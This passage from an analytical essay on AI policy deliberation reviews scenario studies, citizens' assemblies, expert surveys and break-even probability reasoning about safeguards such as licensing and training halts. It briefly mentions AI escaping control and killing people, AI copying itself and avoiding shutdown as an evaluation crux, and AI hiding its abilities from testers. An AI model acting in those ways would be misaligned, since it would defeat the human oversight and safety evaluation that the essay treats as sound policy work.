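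Many of the evaluators had also helped to develop the methods. Lempert, who helped create robust decision-making, took part in the fisheries experiment, the study of computer-found scenarios and the Californian workshops. Phadnis and colleagues and Wester evaluated workshops that they or their own teams had run. All of them reported some unwelcome results, such as how hard scenario discovery is to explain, which makes their favourable results more believable. But participants may be kinder about a method when its designers are asking, and developers choose cases where they expect their method to work.

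The participants also shared an interest in a good plan. Everyone at the Californian agency wanted a reliable water supply, and a single organisation could make the decision. In a dispute over licensing, an AI company might gain from a deadlock and could send witnesses to question the futures until time ran out. The Colorado study came closer to such a dispute, since the states were competing for the same water, but none of them wanted the reservoirs to run dry.

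To test the methods on people with opposing views, researchers would have to recruit them deliberately. They could choose people who strongly favour a halt on AI training and people who strongly oppose it, then randomly assign mixed groups to discuss either forecasts or a set of futures. They would need to ask everyone, before and after the discussion, which safeguards they could accept and, separately, how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The answers would show whether people had agreed on a policy while still disagreeing about the odds, as supporters of these methods expect.

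These methods are harder to apply to human extinction. The Swedish officials could name an acceptable failure rate for each goal, such as one flood in 100 years, but few people would accept any such rate for extinction. The Californian agency's biggest improvement, from 120 failures to 30, came from reviewing its plan as conditions changed. That worked because the agency could run short of water one year and still build more capacity the next.

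## What lay people have done with scenarios of AI policy

Julia Barnett, Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos, of Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam, have asked members of the public to judge AI policies by reading short stories about the future. The stories are about harms from generative AI in news and social media, such as political manipulation and lost jobs. These harms are far milder than human extinction and more familiar to most people.

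Scenarios have become common in computing research. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten years of publications in *Scenarios in Computing Research* and found 59 papers that used scenarios to explore new technology. AI was the main subject of 21, all but one of which appeared in 2022 or later.

### Rating a story with and without a law

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) asked the language model GPT-4 to write three stories about each of 50 harms, set in the United States in 2029. They then gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to disclose certain uses of AI, and asked it to rewrite each story as if that law were in force. Two of the researchers checked that the stories showed the intended harm. They dropped 11 harms, including discrimination, that GPT-4 could not depict reliably, which left 117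 pairs of stories.

In one original story, a reader called Mary feels trapped in a stream of highly partisan news. In the rewritten version, AI-generated articles are labelled, so she questions them and looks for human writers who argue the opposite.

The raters were 234 US residents from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each read three original stories paired with their rewritten versions, and scored every story from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility, the number of people the harm could affect, and how much the harm falls on vulnerable groups. Six people rated each pair, and half of them read the original first so that the order would not favour either version.

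The average severity rating was 3.66, and it fell by 0.38 when the story included the law. For Mary's story, it fell by 2 points, from 4.67. Ratings fell significantly for seven of the ten groups of harms, including those to politics and work, but not for education, security or social cohesion.

This is a practical way to consult the public, since people can say whether one story is worse than another without understanding how AI works. But the text GPT-4 generated determined how well the law worked in each story. In a rewritten story about a fabricated political scandal, for example, the whole news audience pays attention to the fact-check. Someone who thinks most people ignore labels would expect the scandal to spread anyway. To test whether the law is robust, the researchers would have needed several versions of each story, including one in which readers ignore the labels and one in which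 foreign websites don't use them.

### Proposing what should be done, and by whom

In 2024 the researchers had chosen the policy, but in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked lay people to suggest policies. They picked ten harms, most of which earlier raters had judged serious, and showed 40 US residents stories about three of them. For each story, participants named four people or organisations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do. After merging duplicates and removing ideas that no policy could carry out, the researchers had 228 proposals.

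Participants gave 27% of these tasks to government, 26% to technology companies and 21% to news publishers. They also gave tasks to schools and trade unions, which laws on AI seldom mention. Fact-checking was the most common suggestion, followed by teaching people to read news and AI output critically.

Another 86 US residents then rated each proposal's priority (low, medium or high) and their agreement with it on a scale from 1 to 7. They liked most of the proposals, and agreement averaged 5.65. But only 10% of the proposals that ranked in the top five for their harm were assigned to the government, far below its share of the original suggestions. One of the highest-priority proposals for its harm, that companies should need users' consent to train personalisation systems, came from a single participant, so keeping only the most frequent ideas would have excluded it.

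"Ban" and "limit" were by far the most common words in the lowest-ranked proposals. This doesn't show that the public would reject a halt on AI training, because the participants were thinking about a newspaper that uses AI to write its articles. Someone who opposes a ban in that case could reasonably support one in a future where AI kills people, which the participants were not shown. The samples were also small, and the researchers did not try to make them representative.

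Lay people can evidently propose many options, but experts still need to check them. Some proposals were impractical, such as automating fact-checking, and some were dangerous, such as having governments punish people for sharing false information.

### Searching for the best combination

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) combined the two earlier studies in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. For three of the harms (political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism), they looked for the best combination of lay people's proposals. There were 31 proposed actions for political manipulation. A policy can include or omit each one, which gives 2³¹ combinations, or just over 2 billion.

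They scored each combination with the formula F = αM − βC + γD, in which:

- M is the perceived reduction in harm. A language model rewrites three stories as if the combination were in force, and another model rates them. M is 0.65 times the fall in severity plus 0.35 times the fall in the number of people affected, averaged over the three stories.
- C is the total cost of the actions. Experts gave each action 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high), or marked it as unworkable.
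- D is the average public rating of the actions, which is the priority from 1 to 3 multiplied by the agreement from 1 to 7.
- α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses, and they add up to 1.

The three parts have different units, so the researchers first expressed each as the number of standard deviations it was from the average of 1,000 random combinations.

Having a model rewrite and rate stories for 2 billion combinations would be too expensive, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates evolution. For political manipulation, the algorithm starts with about 200 random combinations and scores them. It then picks "parents", favoring high scorers, and usually swaps some of their actions to produce new combinations. It occasionally adds or removes an action at random, keeps the three best combinations from each round, and stops after several rounds without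 improvement.

The algorithm therefore looked at only a tiny fraction of the 2 billion combinations and may have missed the best one. Whenever cost counts, about 4.2 million combinations remain, because the experts considered only 22 of the 31 actions workable. Each search covered one harm and one set of weights, took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180.

The experts who scored the costs were the researchers themselves, whose fields include law, policy and journalism. They agreed only moderately with one another. They recommend that governments that use the method appoint their own panels.

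### How well the model stood in for people

To see whether a model could replace human raters, the researchers asked 109 US residents to rate 18 stories about the three harms. The ratings from the best model they tried, OpenAI's o3-mini, correlated with the human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations are fairly high, but with only 18 stories they are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the true correlation for plausibility could be from about 0.2 to 0.85.

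People also disagreed a great deal with one another. In the 2024 study, agreement between raters was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 means everyone agrees. A model that matches the average person may therefore be a poor guide to what any particular person thinks, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to find policies that people with opposing views can accept.

The formula also depends on how far a rating falls when a story is rewritten to include a policy, and a model could rank stories correctly but exaggerate that fall. The researchers compared o3-mini with two Claude models, whose ratings were lower but fell by similar amounts. They add that a bias in favour of rewritten stories would not change which policy comes out best. This is true if the bias is the same for every policy, but a model might be more optimistic about transparency rules, say, than about fact-checking.

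The results give some reason to worry about this. The table shows averages over the three harms for each set of weights.

| Priority | Weights (harm, cost, public rating) | Actions chosen | Fall in severity | Fall in number affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| Harm only | 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Mostly harm | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
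| Public rating ignored | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| Cost ignored | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Mostly public rating | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| Mostly cost | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

With equal weights, the algorithm usually chose a single action, which reduced severity nearly three quarters as much as eleven actions did. For political manipulation, the chosen action was for technology companies to be transparent about how they collect and use data. One well-chosen action may prevent most of the harm, or a language model may write a milder story whenever its prompt includes a policy. Researchers could test the second explanation by including a useless policy, such as a new logo for the regulator, and seeing whether severity still falls.

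The formula also favours short lists because it adds up costs but averages public ratings. For example, requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI has a cost of 1 and a public rating of 19.7, while giving people more control over their social media feeds has a cost of 1.75 and a rating of 14.7. Adding the second measure to the first raises the total cost to 2.75 and lowers the average rating to 17.2, so it is worth including only if the stories improve enough to make up for both.

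### Changing the weights or changing the future

Users can change the weights to see how the best policy depends on what people care about, which is useful to a group whose members have different values. The data transparency rule appeared in 69% of the final policies for political manipulation, so people who disagree about how much cost matters might still agree on it.

However, changing the weights does not change how the world turns out. In every story, the harm occurs in the United States about five years from now. None of the stories describes a future in which the harm never appears, or in which the rule fails because the worst material comes from abroad. The policy that scores best under given weights may therefore still do badly in other futures.

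A halt on AI training would also be hard to assess this way. The cost score covers only the burden on whoever has to act, so it leaves out patients who would wait longer for a new medicine. The highest score for a workable action is 3, which the panel gave to teaching digital literacy in schools, so a halt could not score higher unless the panel ruled it out.

Researchers could adapt the method to test robustness by replacing the three similar stories with rival futures, including one in which the harm never happens, and reporting the score in each future instead of the average. They could then choose policies by their worst score or largest regret. Barnett and colleagues see their results as a starting point for deliberation, and a table of scores by future would give participants more to discuss than a single winning combination.

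### Assemblies and panels on AI

People have also met in person to deliberate on AI. In 2023, the People's Panel on AI brought together people from across England for a week to hear from experts and follow the UK's AI Safety Summit. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023). Its success would depend heavily on which future comes about, since it could do little if the leading countries refused to join.

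The most thoroughly documented recent case is an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center, part of a federal university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing to take part for four days, and a weighted draw chose 40 of them to match the population as closely as possible.

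The assembly met over two weekends. Members heard from experts and two national politicians on the first day. On the second day they questioned more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups. They reduced these to five on the third day and set objectives for each. On the last day they wrote proposals and voted on them. The final 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, an independent audit body and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

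The published programme has no step in which members compared policies across futures. Such a step could have been useful for the tax, for instance, which would raise little money if AI progress stalls and might be hard to collect if a few foreign companies take over the market, as they do in one of the UK government's scenarios.

The programme also moved members away from a worry they probably arrived with, that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about this, slightly more than were concerned about job losses. Members said in their preamble that AI should have limited power to make decisions on its own. But none of their proposals deals specifically with systems that escape control, while a whole group of them concerns work. Members could choose only five issues, and may have preferred problems they could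 picture.

In an exit survey, the members rated the organisers highly for neutrality and said, on average, that they had become more favourable towards AI. The AI centre that organised the event might have influenced them, since its own professor gave the main introduction. They may also have become less afraid of AI as they understood it better. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much either mattered.

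A different kind of assembly met in Edinburgh on 26 March 2026. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) calls it a stakeholder assembly because most of the 99 participants came from government, health care, finance, universities and civil society, though some were members of the public. They discussed infrastructure, AI adoption, and ethics and governance. The University of Edinburgh then published 16 recommendations, which it says were shaped by the discussions but are not a verbatim record of them.

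Several of these would benefit the university, including long-term funding for the national supercomputer it hosts and a standing citizens' assembly on AI with the university as its partner. The participants may well have wanted both, but an assembly that compares safeguards should let its members write or approve the final text, as the Swiss one did.

A standing assembly would still be a good way to compare policies across futures, because analysts could rerun their tests between meetings and members could return a year later to see whether any signposts had appeared. The Edinburgh event would not have tested safeguards against catastrophe, since the report defers questions of national security.

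### What experts said in a policy Delphi

Experts have considered future AI policies differently. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi survey designed to bring out disagreements instead of resolving them. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy and received answers over two rounds in mid-2024 from 29, only two of whom worked in industry.

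Respondents rated a series of statements about the future by how probable and how desirable each one was. One was that robust global governance of AI would exist by the end of the decade, which 86% of those who answered called desirable but only 28% thought likely. Another was that governments would severely restrict larger and more capable models on safety grounds within a few years. About half thought this desirable, and 46% called it unlikely.

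These answers show what experts want and what they expect governments to do, but not how a policy would perform. Someone could think a restriction on large models is unlikely to be adopted and still believe it would work well in a future with dangerous AI and badly in one without. To learn this, Ojanen and colleagues would have needed to ask about each policy in each future. Many respondents wanted more citizen participation, but when they had to rank priorities for AI governance, they put it last. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that doubts about feasibility were part of the reason. An assembly that didn't separate whether a policy would be adopted from whether it would work could drop a useful safeguard because its members expected politicians to reject it.

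Neither the Swiss assembly nor the policy Delphi tested safeguards against catastrophic scenarios. Barnett and her colleagues came closest to the right method, but the harms they studied were much smaller.

### A trial that organisers could run

A trial that brings together committed supporters and opponents of a halt could be fairly modest. The numbers below are suggestions based on the Swiss assembly and the earlier experiments.

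The organisers would recruit 240 people and divide them into 24 groups of ten, each with four people who strongly favour a halt on AI training, four who strongly oppose one and two who are undecided. Twelve groups, chosen at random, would compare safeguards across futures, and the other twelve would work with probabilities.

Many small groups are better than one large assembly because people in the same room influence one another. If answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, say, 240 people in groups of ten give about as much information as 240 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 126 people who answered alone. That is enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation between the two conditions, but a smaller one might not be detected.

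In Switzerland, 7,000 letters drew 177 volunteers, so 20,000 letters might draw about 500. A two-day event might attract a few more, but the organisers would also have to find enough people with strong views, or accept people with milder views if they could not.

**Safeguards and futures.** Every group would consider the same four safeguards: incident reporting, licensing with tests before release, a commitment to halt training if agreed signposts appear, and an immediate halt. They would also read the same six futures, each a page long:

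1. AI progress stalls at about today's level.
2. Progress continues, and criminals misuse AI widely.
3. AI stays under control but replaces a large share of workers.
4. Superhuman AI stays under control and brings large benefits.
5. AI escapes control and does severe damage, but people recover.
6. AI escapes control and kills most people.

For each safeguard in each future, a sceptic and a worried expert would write separate short paragraphs on what the safeguard would achieve. This would avoid the problem in the 2024 study, where the verdict on whether the law worked came from a single language model. The organisers could also test the stories online beforehand to check whether one future is much more vivid or harder to follow than the others. This pilot could be similar to the study by Barnett and colleagues, which paid 234 raters $3.25 each, or about $760 in total.

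Four safeguards in six futures make 24 combinations, which take four hours at ten minutes each. The two-day timetable gives both conditions the same amount of discussion.

| | Groups that compare futures | Groups that work with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning | Introduction to AI and the safeguards, with a witness from each camp | The same |
| Saturday afternoon | Discuss two of the safeguards in each future | Discuss experts' estimates of how likely each future is, and try to agree on the odds |
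| Sunday morning | Discuss the other two safeguards in each future | Use the odds to compare all four safeguards |
| Sunday afternoon | Recommend one or more safeguards, then vote privately | The same |

Published estimates mostly concern catastrophe, so the organisers would have to ask a panel of experts from both camps to estimate the odds of all six futures. They would show participants the whole range of answers. Half the groups in each condition would start with the mildest future and half with the worst, because the first story may affect how participants judge the others.

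Participants would privately rate how acceptable they find each safeguard, from 0 to 10, before the event, straight after it and three months later. The main result would be the gap between supporters and opponents of a halt. If supporters gave a safeguard 9 and opponents gave it 2 beforehand, and the scores afterwards were 7 and 4, the gap would have narrowed from 7 points to 3. The organisers should report the gap separately for each safeguard, since most people may accept incident reporting from the start.

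At the same three times, participants would estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by a set date, with everyone using the same date and the same definition of catastrophe. If these estimates converged along with the ratings, the discussion might simply have persuaded people about the odds.

Participants would also state their break-even probability, the lowest chance of catastrophe at which they would support a halt. Two people who both put the chance at 5% may still disagree because one would support a halt at 1% and the other only at 20%. Their answers would show how much of the original dispute was about values.

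Finally, the organisers would record the discussions and count how often each group went back to arguing about the odds. They would also ask participants how likely the materials had made each future seem, to check whether anyone had assumed that all six were equally likely. People who did not help design the method should analyse the answers, following a plan they publish before the first group meets.

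The trial would cost more than the Swiss assembly because it would take 480 days of participants' time (240 people for two days) rather than 160. A third set of 12 groups could receive only the introduction and discuss the safeguards freely. That would show how much people change their minds just from spending a weekend with others who disagree, but it would need another 120 participants. If money were short, dropping these groups would be better than shrinking the first two sets.

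## Whether the methods get past the dispute over catastrophe estimates

Until somebody runs such a trial, the claim that these methods get people past the dispute over the odds rests mostly on argument. Lempert (2025) makes an ambitious version of the claim in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, whose title refers to the rapid growth in human activity and its effects on the planet since about 1950. He says experts usually bring their knowledge to policy as predictions, which can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in a complex and deeply uncertain world. He recommends that they instead use several models at once, expect surprises, and work out robust options with the public. He thinks this can "repair the fractured conversations among policy experts, decisionmakers, and the public".

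Lempert (2015) warned that competing analyses can add to gridlock. This is a good reason to stop arguing about forecasts, but it doesn't show that arguing about options would be more productive. The water and transport cases suggest the methods can start useful conversations, but none of the researchers measured whether opponents moved closer to agreement.

### Policies that suit both views of AI

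In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They call a catastrophic loss of control by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They don't expect to convince the people who fear it, because the two camps start from different assumptions and interpret the same evidence differently.

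They think a compromise would fail because protection against one danger can make the other worse. Governments would have to put control of AI in a few hands to contain a superintelligence. But to limit the harm that people do with ordinary AI, governments should prevent that concentration, often by making powerful AI more widely available.

They also reject cost-benefit analysis, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model from which to calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe. Analysts are just as unsure what each policy would do, including whether some policies would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

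Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policymakers to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They also want governments to avoid restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main recommendation is resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and limit the damage. Measures to build it include funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government, setting up early-warning systems, requiring companies to report harmful incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They call these "no regret" policies and hope both camps can support them.

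Some members of both camps already agree on some policies. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay for Asterisk with three people who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies build superintelligence within a few years. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, grew partly out of a two-day workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. All five think that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during and after training, and that governments need more expertise. They also agree that current AI systems should not control critical systems on their own.

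This is probably the best available evidence that people can agree on AI policies without agreeing about catastrophe. But the group was small and chose to work together, and a sixth person, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, brought them together and wrote the first draft. They also reached agreement by talking, without models or tables of futures, so the essay supports starting from the options more than it supports any particular method of doing so.

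### The objection that these policies are too weak

People who think catastrophe is likely can support every policy on that list and still expect those policies to fail. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years. The group expects this to lead to models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurances about what AI can't do would no longer apply. In the joint essay, the group says that people can control weaker systems without solving alignment (training AI to behave as people intend), but that this will probably fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. An auditor might then report that a system is dangerous when nobody can do anything about it.

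Sarma and colleagues raise a similar worry about timing. Some leaders of AI companies expect AI that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years. If these leaders are right, much of the preparation that Sarma and colleagues recommend may come too late, but they see this as a reason to hurry.

The objection is serious because a policy can pass the "no regret" test just by being cheap. The test rules out policies that do harm if the danger never appears, but it doesn't require a policy to help much if the danger does appear.

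CFG's *AI Preparedness* shows what such a test can leave out. CFG assessed more than forty policies for Europe against its five core scenarios, which range from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own development, and kept twenty. CFG says it preferred robust, tractable measures to those that suit only one scenario or face strong political resistance. The twenty include research on AI safety and tools for verifying international agreements, but neither a licence for training large models nor a halt.

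The list also includes special zones with faster permits for data centres. CFG judges that these would strengthen Europe's position in every scenario, but someone who fears advanced AI might think they do harm in all of them. A policy is therefore robust only for people who share the goals the analysts tested it against.

Narayanan and Kapoor also go beyond their own "no regret" list. They recommend cautiously promoting competition, including through open-weight models, though they admit this could make superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Their recommendation makes sense if superintelligence is unlikely enough, which is a judgement about the odds.

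### Deriving the break-even probability

The odds matter whenever a safeguard costs something in one future and helps in another. To see how much they matter, suppose there are only two futures, a good one and a bad one, and p is the probability of the bad one. Compared with a milder policy, a safeguard scores c points lower in the good future and L points higher in the bad one. Its expected advantage is

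p × L − (1 − p) × c.

This is positive when p × (L + c) is greater than c, so the safeguard is the better choice when

p > c ÷ (c + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. In the invented scores used earlier to compare safeguards, licensing scored 75 and incident reporting 90 when progress was slow, so c is 15. When progress was fast and systems were hard to control, licensing scored 40 and reporting 10, so L is 30. The break-even probability is 15 ÷ 45, or one third.

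However, a scale from 0 to 100 cannot reflect how bad extinction would be. Suppose the bad future under incident reporting scores −1,445 instead of 10, while licensing still scores 40. L is then 1,485, and the break-even probability falls to 15 ÷ 1,500, or 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in which people with opposing views tried to find out why they disagreed about the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the median estimate was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among people concerned about AI. If that catastrophe is the bad future, the table shows which policy each camp should prefer when c stays at 15.

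| Loss averted (L) | Break-even probability | Sceptics, at 0.12% | Concerned, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33% | Incident reporting | Incident reporting |
| 135 | 10% | Incident reporting | Licensing |
| 1,485 | 1% | Incident reporting | Licensing |
| 14,985 | 0.1% | Licensing | Licensing |

The camps prefer the same policy when the threshold is above both of their estimates or below both. They prefer different policies when it falls between the estimates, which happens whenever L is between 4 and about 830 times c.

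The calculation assumes that licensing always prevents the loss. If it worked only one time in ten, L would fall from 1,485 to about 149 and the threshold would rise from 1% to about 9%. People who agree on the odds and the cost can therefore still disagree about licensing if one of them doubts that it works.

It also leaves out the future in which progress continues and criminals misuse AI widely, where licensing scored 20 points more than reporting. Someone who gave that future more than a 43% chance and the uncontrollable one no chance would still prefer licensing. Pointing this out may persuade a sceptic better than another argument about extinction.

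Choosing by regret doesn't avoid the odds either. With two options and two futures, the largest regret is L without the safeguard and c with it, so the regret rule favours the safeguard whenever L is greater than c. Expected scores give the same result when p is one half, so a sceptic who accepted the regret rule would be acting as though catastrophe had an even chance, over 400 times the median sceptic's estimate.

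### Why the two camps stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports the study behind these estimates, which took place in April and May 2023. The study recruited 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other members of the effective altruism community recommended them.

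Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and discussed them online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this change had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

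The researchers considered four explanations. They found moderate evidence against the idea that people had made too little effort or had misunderstood one another, since each camp could summarise the other's arguments well.

Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that knowing the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The camps also tended to find different questions informative, so evidence that settled one camp's doubts would often leave the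 other's unchanged. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

Expectations about the longer term explained much more of the disagreement. Both camps thought AI would probably exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

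The remaining explanation was that the two groups see the world differently. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and was more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later reported the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they strongly disagreed, so its medians don't show what experts in general think. It is better evidence that more discussion of the odds won't settle the dispute, since the participants had far more time and expertise than members of a citizens' assembly would.

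The thousand-year figures may be the most useful for policy. If sceptics expect serious danger but think it is centuries away, they have reason to support research and monitoring now. They have much less reason to support a halt, which would give up benefits today to prevent harm to their distant descendants.

Lempert and S. Turner demonstrate robust decision-making for parties who disagree about the nature of the problem itself, using a model of a lake as their example. Their 2020 paper is listed by the DMDU Society, a network of researchers on decision-making under deep uncertainty. People can recover from a bad decision about a lake more often than from one about extinction risk.

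### Separating ignorance from probability

A newer proposal, Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), would change the question that experts answer. Lohn argues that a probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. If you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one of the six faces has a star. Lohn calls this a belief of one sixth. Up to four faces could have a star, so the plausibility of rolling one is four sixths. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one third, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

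Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests dividing an expert's view into three parts that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't, or 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't and 99.6% ignorant. Both views give 25% because the probability is the certainty of catastrophe divided by the total certainty, leaving out ignorance.

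A sceptic who says 0.1% could be almost as ignorant, with 0.0004% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3996% certainty of none and 99.6% ignorance. The two experts' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but both would call catastrophe more than 99% plausible and say they have almost no evidence that it will happen.

Nobody has asked the two camps to divide their views this way, so they may not be so close. Sceptics who think history shows that the world changes slowly may count that history as strong evidence against catastrophe. Even if the camps agreed that they are mostly ignorant, they would still have to choose a policy. A break-even probability of 1% or 10% lies between a belief of almost zero and a plausibility of almost one, so comparing them doesn't show which policy to choose. The camps would then be arguing about how much a society should spend to guard against something that nobody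 understands, which is at least a question that citizens are competent to discuss.

### Sorting the safeguards

We can use the break-even probability to sort real safeguards by whether the two camps can agree on them. Nobody has measured c or L for these policies, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

| Safeguard | Loss if the danger never appears | Do the camps dispute this loss? | Where the threshold probably lies |
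|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Staff time and some loss of confidentiality | Hardly | Near zero, below both camps' estimates |
| Outside audits that cannot block a release | Fees, and access for outsiders to company secrets | A little | Near zero |
| Security rules | Cost of protection, and possibly fewer open-weight models | Yes, if they restrict open-weight models | Near zero for protecting private models, but inside the disputed range if they restrict open ones |
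| Licensing | Delays, less competition and less freedom | Strongly | Inside the disputed range, and some sceptics deny that there is a threshold |
| Immediate halt on training | Delayed benefits and lost investment | Strongly | Inside the disputed range |

Incident reporting is the easiest case because it is useful even if catastrophe never comes. Regulators could learn from ordinary failures, such as a medical system that gives wrong doses. If that benefit outweighs the burden of reporting, c is negative and reporting is the better choice at any probability of catastrophe, including zero, which is what "no regret" means in the formula.

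Outside audits are nearly as easy, as long as the auditors only publish what they find. If a company needs the auditor's approval before it can release a model, the audit works as a licence, and sceptics will see its burden differently. Both sides may still be able to agree on a short delay. Kapoor and Narayanan say in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that voluntary evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities.

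Governments may not act even when experts agree. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the same essay that they had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although both camps want all three. They blame a political system with too many opportunities to block legislation. The probability of catastrophe may therefore have less effect on whether these policies are adopted than it seems to in public debate.

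Security rules are harder to classify because they include very different measures. Both camps have reason to want companies to protect their private models from thieves, and hospitals and power grids to protect themselves from AI-assisted attacks. But some people who fear catastrophe would also ban the release of powerful open-weight models, since criminals could download them too. Narayanan and Kapoor think open models improve competition and help researchers study AI risks. In their view, a ban would give up large benefits in the future they consider most likely, so whether it is worthwhile again depends on the odds of catastrophe.

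With licensing, the two sides disagree about L as well as c. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make catastrophes more likely because it creates single points of failure. If many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. On this view, L is zero or negative, so no value of p makes licensing worthwhile. Supporters reply that a government can't supervise a technology that anyone may build.

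People who worry mostly about national power have similar disagreements. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes meetings where participants disagreed about whether America's advantage comes from controlling AI or from spreading it. An assembly could ask both sides for evidence, which would probably be more productive than asking for another estimate of extinction risk.

People who expect AI to cure diseases within ten years should think a halt would mean a very large loss, while people who expect AI to be a normal technology should think the loss would be smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits come slowly, as organisations learn to use AI, and much of that learning could continue with existing models. Some sceptics about catastrophe might therefore put this loss, c, lower than the enthusiasts do, though they would still object to the restriction on freedom.

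A halt that depends on a signpost has a much lower break-even probability than an immediate halt. Suppose an immediate halt loses 30 points in the good future and averts a loss of 1,485 in the bad one. It breaks even if the bad future has a probability of about 2%. Now suppose a government halts training only if testers find agreed dangerous abilities, which happens in 5% of good futures and 50% of bad ones. The expected loss in the good future falls to 1.5 points and the expected gain in the bad one to 742.5, so the break-even probability falls to 1.5 ÷ 744, or about 0.2%.

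This threshold is still slightly above the median sceptic's 0.12%, but close enough that a somewhat better test would bring the camps into agreement. Evaluations of dangerous abilities are a candidate, since they mattered to both camps in the adversarial collaboration. However, someone who expects AI to hide its abilities would put the chance of a warning far below 50%. If the signpost appeared in only 5% of bad futures, the same rate as in good ones, it would be uninformative and the threshold would return to 2%.

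### How bad extinction is

People who agree on the odds may still disagree about L. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and an investor, who may weigh security against innovation differently. Such differences can be enormous when the possible outcome is extinction.

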